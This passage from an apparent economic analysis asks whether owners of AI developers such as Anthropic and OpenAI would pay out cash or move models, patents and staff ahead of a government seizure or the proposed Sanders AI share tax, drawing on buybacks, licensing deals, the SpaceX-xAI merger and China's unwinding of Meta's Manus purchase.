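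Porcaro (2026) argued in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that the government might get control of a company for much less than its full value. If a company has 100 million shares at $2 each, taking them all would cost the government $200 million, but taking 51 percent would give it control for $102 million. Control might cost even less if most of the votes belong to special shares with no claim on the profits.

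Anthropic was about to offer shares to the public in November 2026 at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. It planned to have two such special shares. A trust set up to protect the company's mission would hold one, which carries the right to appoint a majority of the board. A company called the Founder LLC would hold the other, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote. According to Anthropic's prospectus, neither share would have a claim on the company's economic value. The government could take these two shares and leave the rest with their owners. Porcaro thinks the same approach may work on other AI companies with lopsided voting rights. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI, for example, owns 26 percent of the stock but can appoint the whole board.

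The price of the two shares would probably not be zero, since control of Anthropic is worth something. Courts usually measure compensation by what the owner lost rather than what the government gained, which helps keep the price low because holders of the control shares would lose no right to profits. But ordinary shareholders could say that the government had taken something from them too, and Porcaro accepts that a court might distrust such a novel approach.

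Porcaro considers the shareholders' case surprisingly weak. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may sometimes put its mission ahead of shareholders' returns, and the prospectus warns that the trust may act against shareholders' interests. The shareholders could reasonably answer that they accepted that risk from a trust with a known purpose, not from a government that might use the company's models for war or give them away. Their claim would be stronger if officials ran the company in a way that destroyed its value.

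A company could also remove the discount in advance by giving the votes to its ordinary shares. At the target valuation, 51 percent of Anthropic would cost about $714 billion. The founders and the trust would lose the control that the special shares were created to give them, but the company would keep its cash and technology. Even if the government paid little, Porcaro expects that engineers might leave, so the government could end up controlling a less valuable company.

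If the government could seize control cheaply, ordinary shareholders would have a reason to want cash out beforehand, which they would not have if it bought the company at full price. Suppose they expect officials to spend 30 cents of every dollar the company has on aims that earn shareholders nothing. For cash, c is then 0.7, even though the government has not taken any of their shares. If the chance of such a seizure is 10 percent, shareholders gain by taking money out only when doing so costs less than 3 cents on the dollar, and tax alone would normally cost them more. The board, which the trust and the Founder LLC choose, would also have to approve the payment.

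### The Sanders bill

Senator Sanders's bill would avoid the cost of buying shares by calling the transfer a tax, for which the government normally owes no compensation. The companies could argue that it is a taking because they would have to pay it in shares instead of money. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to compensate raisin growers for the part of their crop it required them to hand over, even though they kept some claim on the proceeds. If the companies won a similar case, c would rise from 0.5 to nearly 1, and they would have little reason to take money out.

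The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would apply to any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centers, computing equipment, large AI models or advanced robotics. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month*, that would include Nvidia, Tesla and Dell as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. The tax, payable in shares, would take effect 90 days after the bill became law. A company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 new ones to the Treasury, regardless of its charter, leaving the government with half. A company that issued too few shares would owe 60 percent instead.

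The Treasury would receive shares of each class. At Anthropic, these would seem to include new copies of the two control shares, so the government would get half of the company's special voting rights along with half of its value.

Companies could not dilute the government's stake afterward, because each time they issued more shares to investors or employees, they would have to issue the same number to the Treasury. Giving staff their shares early would not avoid this, because the initial tax would match those shares too.

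The bill does not limit cash dividends or sales of assets at a fair price to unrelated buyers. Unlike the British Acts, it has no backdated start. The Treasury could write regulations to carry out the tax, but using that power to recover dividends paid before the tax began would be hard to justify.

Suppose a company is worth $1,000, including $100 in cash, and has 100 shares. The table shows what its owners would have left after the tax, ignoring other taxes, if they acted before it took effect.

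| What the company does before the tax | Cash paid to owners | Value of the shares they keep | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $500 | $500 |
| Pays a dividend of $100 | $100 | $450 | $550 |
| Buys back 10 shares at $10; the Treasury gets 90 new shares | $100 | $450 | $550 |
| Buys back 10 shares at $10; the Treasury gets 100 new shares | $100 | $426 | $526 |
| Buys back 20 shares at $5; the Treasury gets 100 new shares | $100 | $400 | $500 |

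The bill does have a rule about buybacks, but its meaning is unclear. It provides that a buyback "shall not reduce the number" of shares used to calculate what the company owes. On one reading, a company that had bought back 10 of its 100 shares would still owe the Treasury 100 new ones. The owners would then hold 90 of the 190 shares in a company worth $900, a stake worth about $426. But that would give the Treasury almost 53 percent, while another clause sets its holding at exactly 50 percent. If that clause prevails, the company owes 90 shares and the buyback saves the owners as much as the dividend does.

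How well the stricter reading works depends on the price of the buyback. Shares cost $10 only if investors think the bill will fail. Once they are certain it will take effect, each share is worth $5, and $100 buys 20 of them. The remaining owners then hold 80 of 180 shares, worth $400, and the owners as a group gain nothing from the buyback. The rule would therefore work best just before the tax takes effect, when owners have the most reason to avoid it, although a dividend would still save them $50.

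The buyback rule also has no starting date. Nvidia has bought back its own shares for years, and the Treasury's stake would be larger if all those purchases counted than if only recent ones did.

Asset sales could save owners more. Selling a data center for its fair price of $300 would save nothing by itself, because the company would still be worth $1,000. But if the company then paid out the $300 along with its $100 of cash, its owners would have $400 plus half of the remaining $600, for a total of $700. In practice, a company could not sell the computers it needs without shrinking its business, so it would probably sell other things first.

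Income tax makes these savings smaller. An American in the top bracket pays 23.8 percent on dividends, including the surtax on investment income. If that owner would otherwise have paid no tax on the money, a dividend saves money only if the bill has more than about a 48 percent chance of taking effect. In 2026 its chance was far lower. It had one sponsor and went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day he introduced it, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). But if it became law, it would be almost certain to take effect, and companies would have 90 days to act. An owner in the top bracket would then save about 26 cents on each dollar of dividends paid during those 90 days.

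Congress could close this gap by backdating the law's start. In 1994 the Supreme Court upheld a tax change that Congress had backdated by a little over a year, though the Court might not allow the longer periods in Britain's 1977 Act. The Sanders bill expires with the present Congress in January 2027, and a new version could treat dividends paid after a chosen date as if the money were still in the company.

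The drafters paid more attention to companies moving abroad. A summary of the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, says its offshore rules are meant to stop companies from leaving to avoid the tax. A foreign company that acquired substantially all of an American AI company's property would count as American if the American company's old shareholders owned more than half of it. It would also count as American if its managers were mainly in the United States and so was at least a quarter of its staff, payroll, assets or income.

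The rules exempt a company that already does substantial business in its new home country, and they apply only when a company moves nearly everything. A developer could therefore sell one model or a set of patents to a foreign buyer without triggering them. If it received a fair price, it could pay out the proceeds as a dividend too.

The bill's requirement that companies separate their AI business from everything else may be the hardest part to enforce. They would also have 90 days to do this, and the tax would then apply only to the AI business. The AI company could not share directors with other businesses, lend to them or own shares in them, and companies in other lines of business could not own shares in it. Microsoft, for instance, apparently could not keep its stake in OpenAI.

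Someone would have to decide which assets count as AI. A large data center would count, because the bill defines one by its power use and cooling. But a technology group also has cash, patents, customer data and engineers who work on several products. If the company in the example belonged to such a group, and the group left the $100 of cash with its other business, the owners would keep that $100 and half of the remaining $900, for a total of $550. They would have the same amount after a dividend, but this way they might owe no dividend tax.

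The old owners would still have an incentive to move value out of the AI company after the split, because they would own only half of it but all of the non-AI company. Each dollar moved to the non-AI company would be worth twice as much to them. For example, the non-AI company could keep the customer data and charge the AI company a high price to use it. The government's directors could object to such a contract after the tax took effect, but the group could sign a twenty-year one beforehand. Britain's 1977 Act let a nationalized company cancel such wasteful contracts, and the Sanders bill has no equivalent.

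## Dividends, buybacks and share sales at AI developers

Limits on dividends matter only if companies have money to pay out. AI developers have mostly spent heavily and relied on investors, but by late 2026 Anthropic had a very large cash balance. OpenAI had less to spare, but it still spent about $7 billion buying shares from its staff. News of the purchases came out in August 2026, two months after politicians began to call for public stakes.

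### How much the two companies could pay out

Anthropic disclosed its finances on October 26, 2026, when it filed publicly to sell shares on the stock market. It had raised about $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). In the first half of the year, it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion.

Most of this money arrived in 2026. According to SmartAsset's *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic had $20 billion at the end of 2025 and $132 billion at the end of September 2026. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025, and its operating loss was $1.3 billion. It also reported a net loss of $104 billion, mostly from notes that convert into shares. These cost more on paper when the company's value rises, but that cost took no cash out of the firm.

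Anthropic's profits are unsteady. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic blamed $5 billion of computing rented at short notice and a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching program. Computing rented at short notice costs much more than computing under long contracts.

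The stock-market listing then brought in far more. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 18 that it was selling 956 million new shares at $83 each, for about $79 billion. The banks that ran the sale took up an option on another 147 million shares, worth about $12 billion. Anthropic had also arranged to sell $26 billion of shares privately to seven technology companies. If all that money arrived, the company had nearly $250 billion, before subtracting fees and its spending since September.

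That is about a sixth of the company's $1.5 trillion valuation in the offering (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The family's copper mine held a similar share of its value in cash but did not need the money, whereas Anthropic had signed purchase contracts and leases worth about $901 billion by mid-November, mostly for computing. Mowshowitz put the figure in the October filing at roughly $800 billion. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gave $417 billion for computing and infrastructure leases alone. Rijo says the commitments run for about two decades, which would average $45 billion a year. At that rate the cash would last between five and six years without any revenue, though the payments will not be spread evenly.

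OpenAI is in a weaker position. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) puts its operating losses at nearly 24 times Anthropic's. That would be more than $13 billion if the comparison is with Anthropic's third quarter, and about $30 billion if it is with the first nine months. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and sought another $30 billion in September, at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors offered less than it had hoped, and by December it was seeking no more than $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It had raised about $11 billion of that.

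### Why a company that needs investors rarely pays a dividend

Investors buy new shares to fund a company's growth, and they will not pay full price if they expect it to hand their money to existing shareholders. A company that pays a large dividend while losing money will also have to ask investors for more sooner.

Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion, has $12 billion in cash and loses $1 billion a month. Its owners think there is a one-in-five chance that the state will take the firm and pay half its value, so each dollar they pay themselves first saves them 10 cents on average, before tax. A dividend of $6 billion would save them $600 million, but the company would then run out of money in six months instead of twelve. If that makes investors 1 percentage point more likely to refuse the next round of funding, and a refusal would ruin the company, the owners lose about $850 million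 on average, so they do better to leave the cash in the company.

OpenAI is close to this case, but Anthropic no longer is. With $250 billion, Anthropic could pay out $50 billion and probably go a long time without raising money from investors. Investors who objected could still sell their shares, but they could not leave the company short of cash by refusing to put in more.

Anthropic has other reasons to keep the money. If a dollar spent on computing would grow to $1.50 during the waiting period, then under the threshold model the owners should leave it in the firm unless they expect to lose more than a third of the $1.50. The people who would approve a dividend may also gain little from it. The trust that appoints most of the board has "financially disinterested trustees", according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and the founders would benefit only through ordinary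 shares they own. Mowshowitz's commentary on the filing has a section titled "There Will Be No Dividends".

In October, Anthropic disclosed that it would contribute shares equal to about 5 percent of the company to a new fund for charitable work on the effects of AI, including lost jobs. At the offering's valuation, those shares would be worth about $75 billion. The gift takes no cash out of the company, so a state that took it over would still get the same assets. The gift is as large as the stake that OpenAI reportedly discussed giving the government. It might weaken the political case for a public stake, but saying that Anthropic intended this would be a guess.

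### Who has sold shares, and who paid

Staff at both companies have been selling shares for years. Employees and early investors sold an estimated $14 billion of shares privately in the five years to June 2026, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026), which draws on a report by the technology news site The Information. OpenAI arranged at least eight sales, which gave its employees more than $9 billion. The table shows four sales whose price and buyer are known.

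| Sale | Valuation of the company | Buyer | Did cash leave the firm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff, May 2025 | $58 billion | Anthropic | Yes |
| OpenAI staff, October 2025, $6.6 billion | $500 billion | Outside investors | No |
| OpenAI staff, reported August 2026, about $7 billion | $852 billion | OpenAI | Yes |
| Existing holders in Anthropic's listing, November 2026, about $2 billion | $1.5 trillion | Stock-market investors | No |

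Accounts of the $6.6 billion sale differ on the year. 李's *IPO前再套现* dates it to October 2024, when OpenAI raised the same amount by issuing new shares. Rahmoune's *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés* (2026) places a sale of nearly $6 billion about a year before the August buyback, which fits 2025. Anthropic also arranged a staff sale in early 2026. In February, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported a plan to let some employees sell shares at a valuation of at least $350 billion.

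OpenAI used its own money for the $7 billion August buyback of shares from current and former employees and sought no outside buyers, according to two people quoted in 第一财经's *OpenAI回购70亿美元员工股份* (2026). A government that took over OpenAI the next day would have acquired a company with $7 billion less cash.

The buyback removed only 0.8 percent of OpenAI's $852 billion value. The 2025 sale had covered 1.3 percent of the company.

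### Fear of a takeover, or ordinary reasons?

OpenAI paid out the $7 billion in the same summer that Trump talked about government stakes and Sanders introduced his bill. The case for a connection rests mainly on that timing, which is uncertain. According to 李, CNBC reported that OpenAI had planned the buyback when it raised money in March. According to Wilson, the company started planning it in June, the week after Trump's remarks of June 5 and the same week it filed draft papers for a stock-market listing.

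Both accounts could be right if OpenAI decided on a buyback in March and began to organize it in June. The price supports the earlier date, because $852 billion was the company's value after the March investment. If the decision was made in March, the June proposals cannot have been the original cause. An earlier worry about nationalization could have been, since Altman speculated publicly about it in March. But a buyback limited to staff would have been an odd response to that worry, because it paid nothing to the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The nonprofit holds 26 percent of the stock and would have received about $1.8 billion from a $7 billion dividend.

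Payouts would also have saved little. If OpenAI had been certain to give the government a 5 percent stake for free, paying out $7 billion beforehand would have kept $350 million from the government. If the chance of giving up the stake had been one in five, the expected saving would have been $70 million. The saving would have been ten times as large under the Sanders bill, if the bill's unclear rule on buybacks allowed the payout, but the bill had little chance of passing.

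Ordinary motives explain the sales well. An engineer may owe income tax on shares before she can sell any of them. If $1 million of shares becomes hers in a year and the tax rate is 40 percent, she needs $400,000 in cash, which she can't raise from the shares until somebody buys them. Staff who can't sell may also leave for a company that lets them. Javier Avalos, who runs a firm that tracks private share prices, said that OpenAI's employees had held fully vested shares for some time and that this puts a company under "a lot of pressure to provide liquidity".

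Staff also sell shares at companies that face no threat of nationalization. According to figures Wilson cites from Carta, a company that manages share records, staff at private companies sold about $1.7 billion of shares in 2025, more than in the two previous years combined. Some companies, including the payments company Stripe and the software company Databricks, had delayed listing, which left their staff waiting for a way to sell. Carta's total must exclude OpenAI, because OpenAI's staff sold almost four times as much in a single month.

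OpenAI may also have thought its shares were underpriced. In September, a month after news of the buyback, it asked investors to value it at $1.4 trillion or more. If it believed that figure, buying back shares at an $852 billion valuation made the remaining shareholders richer. They would gain only if they kept the company, so owners who expected to lose it would not have this motive.

Anthropic's prospectus is a different kind of evidence, because a company has to tell investors what might go wrong. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists possible nationalization among the political risks. Porcaro thought the filing might omit the danger of a seizure at a discount. Both could be right if Anthropic warned of nationalization in general but not of a discounted seizure through its control shares. A warning reveals little about what Anthropic's managers expect,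 because leaving out a risk can lead to a lawsuit and the filing lists about 94 pages of risks, including human extinction.

### Signs that would point to a takeover

Staff who were sure that the state would seize their company without payment would sell every share they could. Existing holders supplied only 2.4 percent of the shares in Anthropic's offering, but the company and its banks control how much holders may sell in a listing. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reports that Anthropic was considering letting holders sell some stock immediately and making them wait longer than usual to sell the rest.

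Fast growth also makes it harder to tell whether shareholders fear seizure. Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled between February and November 2026, partly because new investors put in money. An employee who expected the share price to double would still expect to gain by keeping her shares, unless she thought the state would take more than half of their value on average. Holding shares in such a company is therefore good evidence that an employee doesn't strongly fear seizure, but it doesn't show whether she mildly fears it.

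A better test is whether sales cluster after political news. OpenAI's eight sales in the five years to June 2026 averaged one every seven or eight months. Ten months passed between the October 2025 sale and news of the August 2026 buyback, so the pace did not increase. One sale can't establish much, but three large buybacks in the six months after Congress took up a serious nationalization bill would be stronger evidence that the company was taking value out early, especially if staff had no new taxes to pay.

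Anthropic's schedule for share sales will make this test harder to apply. Most existing holders have agreed not to sell until set dates, listed in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Directors, staff and former staff other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading, worth about $26 billion at the offering price. Another 303 million shares can be sold from December 15, the same number from January 5, 353 million each from January 19 and February 2, and 1.7 billion after the annual results. The new Congress begins on January 3, two days before one of these dates. If staff sell heavily that week, it may look as though they fear a new version of the Sanders bill, when they have simply become free to sell.

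Researchers can also compare how fast insiders and outsiders sell. If executives who deal with the government sell faster than investment funds that bought in the same year, the executives may know something about a takeover that the funds do not. The comparison has to allow for how much of each seller's wealth is in the company, because an engineer with one large holding has more reason to sell than a fund with hundreds of holdings. It can't be applied to OpenAI's August buyback, which was open only to current and former staff.

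Sellers in a hurry accept low prices. OpenAI's staff sold shares in August at the March valuation, well below the $1.4 trillion that the company sought in September. This gap is weak evidence of a discount for speed, because the August price matched the last funding round and investors then balked at paying much more. In Anthropic's offering, sellers got $83 a share, above the expected range of $70 to $78. A clearer sign of a hurried sale would be a large holder selling privately for much less than other buyers were paying that week.

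Borrowing to pay shareholders would be the strongest sign that a developer was taking value out before nationalization, because it leaves the next owner with the debt. The family did this when it borrowed $60 million against the mine. There is no sign that OpenAI or Anthropic has done so. OpenAI raised $122 billion by selling shares a few months before its buyback, and the money Anthropic raised in November went into the company. A developer with $900 billion of computing to pay for has an obvious reason to borrow, but that would not explain a loan whose proceeds went straight to shareholders.

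By these tests, fear of a takeover isn't needed to explain anything the two companies have done with their cash or shares. The largest movement of money since June was into Anthropic, whose owners let it take in up to $118 billion from new investors. That would have been foolish if they thought the state was about to seize the company without payment.

### What a stock-market listing changes

Both companies were preparing to list before the political argument began. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft filing to regulators on June 1, four days before Trump's remarks (Anthropic, 2026), and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19. OpenAI disclosed its own confidential filing on June 8 and warned that a listing "may be a while" (*Anthropic IPO Preview*). Later that month it was considering a delay until 2027 in hope of a $1 trillion valuation (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its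 IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). In September Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). By December OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027.

Listing a company on the stock market gradually spreads any future loss over more people. The shares in Anthropic's offering came to 8.4 percent of the company, so its earlier holders would still bear most of the loss from a seizure. MarketWatch calculates that about 2.75 billion shares, roughly a fifth of those outstanding, will be free to trade by February 2. Small investors could receive up to 20 percent of the offering. As savers and pension funds buy shares, taking half the company without paying would upset more voters.

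A listing also makes it easier for the state to buy a stake. The government needed Intel's consent to take a stake in it, but if Congress provided the money, officials could buy ordinary shares in Anthropic on the exchange without asking the company. The founders and the trust would still keep control.

Once an AI developer is listed, staff can sell their shares on the exchange instead of back to the firm, so the firm keeps its cash. OpenAI has delayed its listing, and until it lists, employees who want to sell need OpenAI to find a buyer or buy the shares itself. It may therefore spend more of its own money on their shares in 2027, for reasons unrelated to any expected nationalization.

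Owners of a listed company will find it harder to take value out quietly. The company has to publish accounts every quarter and disclose sizable deals with its directors and main shareholders, which makes tunneling riskier. It must also announce a dividend at least ten days before the date that determines who receives it. In the earlier models, owners who feared provoking the state preferred hidden methods, and these rules block some of them. Anthropic will still have more freedom than most listed companies, because Nasdaq exempts companies controlled by one holder from some of its rules on independent directors.

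Insider-trading law bars an executive who is negotiating a government stake from selling shares until the important information she has learned becomes public. Executives can avoid this problem by scheduling sales in advance, but American rules require them to wait at least 90 days before the first sale. The tax in the Sanders bill would take effect 90 days after the bill became law, so an executive who scheduled her sales that day would be too late. She could sell sooner without a schedule if she had no inside information.

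Listing also changes the argument about compensation. Before November, the best evidence of Anthropic's market value was what a few private investors had agreed to pay. The shares now have a daily market price, but it moves a great deal. They opened at $111.50 and closed the second day at $88.30. With 13.4 billion shares outstanding, that is a difference of about $310 billion, so the valuation date a court chose could matter more than any legal argument. Owners also cannot ask for a share price from before the threat, because trading began after five months of talk about public stakes.

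The two control shares don't trade, so they have no market price. The shares of Google's parent, Alphabet, provide indirect evidence of their value. Porcaro notes that Alphabet's non-voting shares trade at only a slight discount, which suggests that ordinary investors pay little for votes. But they might pay far more for enough votes to run the company.

Researchers could eventually use Anthropic's share price to gauge how seriously investors take the prospect of a takeover. Suppose a senator introduces a bill to take half of Anthropic without payment, and the shares fall 2 percent that day while the rest of the market stays level. Investors would lose half their money if the bill took effect, so a 2 percent fall implies that they now think a takeover is about 4 percentage points more likely. Researchers would need to compare Anthropic with companies outside AI, because the bill would also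 hurt AI companies such as Nvidia. They could then check whether Anthropic's executives sold more shares than usual in the following weeks. They can't run this test on OpenAI, because its shares have no daily price.

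## Moving models, intellectual property and staff out of AI developers

Cash makes up only about a sixth of Anthropic's market value. Investors pay for the rest because they expect its models, research and staff to earn a great deal. A government that took over the company would probably want those more than the cash. In some ways they are easier to move than copper, although owners can't ship them out the same way.

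### What the state would still get

A model's weights can be copied like any other computer file. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). If each took up one byte, the file would fit on an ordinary external hard drive, and a 10-gigabit connection could send it abroad in under 40 minutes. Developers make weights harder to copy to protect them from theft. Anthropic, for example, limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. But the people who set those limits work for the company's owners, who could have them lifted.

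Unlike copper, model weights can be copied. If the owners made a copy before the takeover, the state would get a working model, but not the only one. How much that matters depends on why the state wanted the model. A government that wants it for its own army would lose little. One that wants revenue would face a competitor with the same product, and one that wants to keep a dangerous model from spreading would lose most of the benefit of the takeover. Owners could also delete the original after copying it, much as Bacardi planned to kill the yeast it left in Santiago.

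Models also lose value quickly. Abiri noted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. A lead can still matter on hard tasks. In a test that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the leading American models completed 28.5.

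In the earlier example, a 10 percent hazard rate tripled the pace of copper mining because owners otherwise had good reason to leave ore in the ground. But if an AI model loses half its value every six months, its owner already has every reason to sell as much use of it as possible today, so the threat of a takeover adds little. If the takeover took a year, the model the state first wanted would lose three quarters of its value in that time. The state would then depend on the company's ability to build the next model, which requires skilled people and computing power.

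An AI developer's staff can resign, and California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Departing engineers may not take files or trade secrets, but they keep what they have learned about which methods work. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and Microsoft offered jobs to him and to any staff who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. If they had left, OpenAI would still have had its model weights, name and contracts, but almost nobody to build the next model. Altman returned within five days.

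AI developers can't move their computing power out, and they rent much of it from companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. A state that took over Anthropic would therefore get its leases and have to pay for them.

| Asset | Can owners move it? | What the state would still get |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, by copying | The same model, but not the only copy, unless the owners delete it |
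| Patents and code | Yes, by assigning them to an affiliate | The use of them at home, but perhaps not the right to sell abroad |
| Know-how | Yes, if people leave | Written records and whoever stays |
| Computing power | No | Leases, any machines the company owns, and the bills |
| Customers | Only if they choose to follow | Contracts, until customers switch to another developer |

Assigning patents to a foreign affiliate would do less damage in the United States than in most of the earlier cases, because American law lets the government use any American patent without the owner's consent. The owner can only sue for payment.

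### Microsoft's licence

Microsoft already has some of OpenAI's technology. Under terms announced in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI and could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end no later than 2030. If the state took over OpenAI in 2027, Microsoft could therefore keep selling the same models, and the government might have to compensate Microsoft if it canceled the licence.

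Microsoft wanted these rights because it had invested more than $13 billion and was building its own products on OpenAI's models. To reassure customers after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that his company had the rights, people and computing power to carry on if OpenAI disappeared. He was responding to a dispute among directors and not to a threat of nationalization.

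Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology doesn't let OpenAI's other shareholders take value out, because the rights belong to Microsoft. Owners who wanted to take value out this way before a takeover would have the developer grant a long, cheap licence to an affiliate of theirs. The state would then own the technology, but the old owners could keep using it through the affiliate.

### Hiring the leaders and leaving the company

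Since 2024 several large technology companies have licensed a start-up's technology and hired its founders and leading researchers without buying the start-up itself. The licence is non-exclusive, and the start-up passes much of the fee to its investors and continues under new leaders.

| Start-up | Buyer and date | Reported payment | What stayed behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft, March 2024 | $650 million | A company with a new chief executive and few of its 70 or so staff |
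| Character.AI | Google, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | The chatbot service and most of its staff |
| Windsurf | Google, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | The product, the brand and about 250 staff |
| Groq | Nvidia, December 2025 | $20 billion | A cloud computing service with a new chief executive |

The buyers said they wanted the talent and technology. Critics suspected that they also wanted to avoid merger reviews, which can take many months, but Britain's competition authority treated the Inflection deal as a merger anyway and then cleared it. Some sellers had pressing commercial reasons for the deals. Inflection, for example, had raised about $1.5 billion but had few ways to make money from its chatbot. There is no sign that any of the four feared nationalization.

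The sale of Windsurf, which makes software for programmers, gives a rough idea of how much value this method preserves. OpenAI had agreed to buy the whole company for about $3 billion, but the deal collapsed, reportedly in part because Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology would have extended to Windsurf's. Google then paid $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire about 40 of its staff. Three days later another start-up, Cognition, agreed to buy the rest of the company for a reported $250 million.

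Google's and Cognition's payments add up to $2.65 billion, about 12 percent less than OpenAI had offered. If 12 percent is the cost of splitting a company this way, owners who expected no compensation from a nationalization would gain by splitting their company once they thought a nationalization was more than 12 percent likely. The state would get the equivalent of the part Cognition bought, which was worth about a tenth of what Google paid. Outside investors may not do as well, because about half of Google's money reportedly went to the people it hired.

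The method would be hard to use on the largest developers. The Groq payment, the biggest of the four, equals just over 1 percent of Anthropic's valuation at its stock-market listing. The few companies that could afford a large part of Anthropic or OpenAI, such as Google and Nvidia, are American too, so the government could still reach the technology.

A developer could still license one valuable part of its research and let the team behind it leave. Delaware law requires a shareholder vote to sell substantially all of a company's assets, but probably not to grant a non-exclusive licence. If the company then paid out the licence fee to shareholders, the state would receive neither the team nor the money.

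### Elon Musk's companies

An owner of several companies can move value from one to another without an outside buyer. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 while he was running Tesla, which was also developing AI. In June 2024 Tesla shareholders sued him in Delaware, alleging that he had diverted staff, computing resources and a business opportunity from Tesla. CNBC had just reported, citing internal Nvidia emails, that he had asked for 12,000 AI chips reserved for Tesla to go to his social network X instead. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to turn the chips on.

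Musk held about 13 percent of Tesla's shares at the time, not counting options. If he owned half of xAI, a dollar of value moved there from Tesla would be worth 50 cents to him instead of 13. This ordinary motive for tunneling would exist without any threat from the state. Musk gave another reason in January 2024, saying he would rather build AI products outside Tesla unless he had about 25 percent of its votes.

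In February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in exchange for shares. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, so xAI's owners received a fifth of the combined company. Musk said the aim was to put data centers in orbit. The valuations matter because he controlled both companies. If xAI had really been worth $150 billion, its owners would have received shares worth $230 billion (a fifth of $1,150 billion), and SpaceX's other shareholders would have borne much of the $80 billion difference.

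The merger may have made xAI harder to nationalize, even though it took nothing out of the United States. A government that wanted xAI would now have to separate it from the company that launches many of its military satellites. An owner might protect an AI developer better by tying it to something the state needs than by sending its patents to Switzerland.

### Manus leaves China

Manus is the only well-known AI company that has moved everything abroad and then faced a government that wanted it back. It makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as research and coding. Its parent, Butterfly Effect, began in China in 2022 and launched Manus in March 2025. According to *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026), the company shut its Chinese offices that July and moved to Singapore, where its parent was newly incorporated. It had little to move besides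 people and code, because its agents run on other companies' models.

Manus had commercial motives for the move. Crellin explains that it let the company get around American limits on investment in Chinese AI firms and Chinese limits on sending technology and capital abroad. An investment by the American venture firm Benchmark had already prompted a US Treasury inquiry, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's *卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026). There is no evidence that the founders expected China to nationalize Manus.

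In December 2025 Meta bought Manus for about $2 billion and announced that no Chinese ownership would remain. China's commerce ministry said in January that it would examine whether the deal complied with its rules on exports and investment. In March the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, summoned two co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials questioned them and then told them they could not leave the country, according to a Financial Times report described in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026).

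On April 27 the commission prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to reverse it. According to the law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), this was the first time China had used its foreign-investment security rules to undo a completed deal. The order referred to the Manus "project" instead of naming a company, which O'Melveny took as a sign that Beijing was focusing on the business's origins in China rather than its incorporation in Singapore. China's export and data rules would not have let it undo the change of ownership.

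Singapore did not object when China blocked the Meta-Manus deal. China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026) reports that Singapore's national development minister, Chee Hong Tat, said a technology company's home government decides whether the company may leave. Switzerland, by contrast, had yielded over German assets only under heavy pressure.

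When China blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, it was unclear at first how anyone could undo a deal that had closed four months earlier. Beijing wanted Manus's Chinese assets returned to their original state within weeks, according to The Next Web's *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China’s block*. Meta cut Manus staff off from its internal data systems at the start of June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). In August, Manus told users that it would delete some of the data they had created since the purchase, as China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) reported. These steps could separate the companies' computer systems, but Meta's engineers would still know whatever they had learned about how Manus worked.

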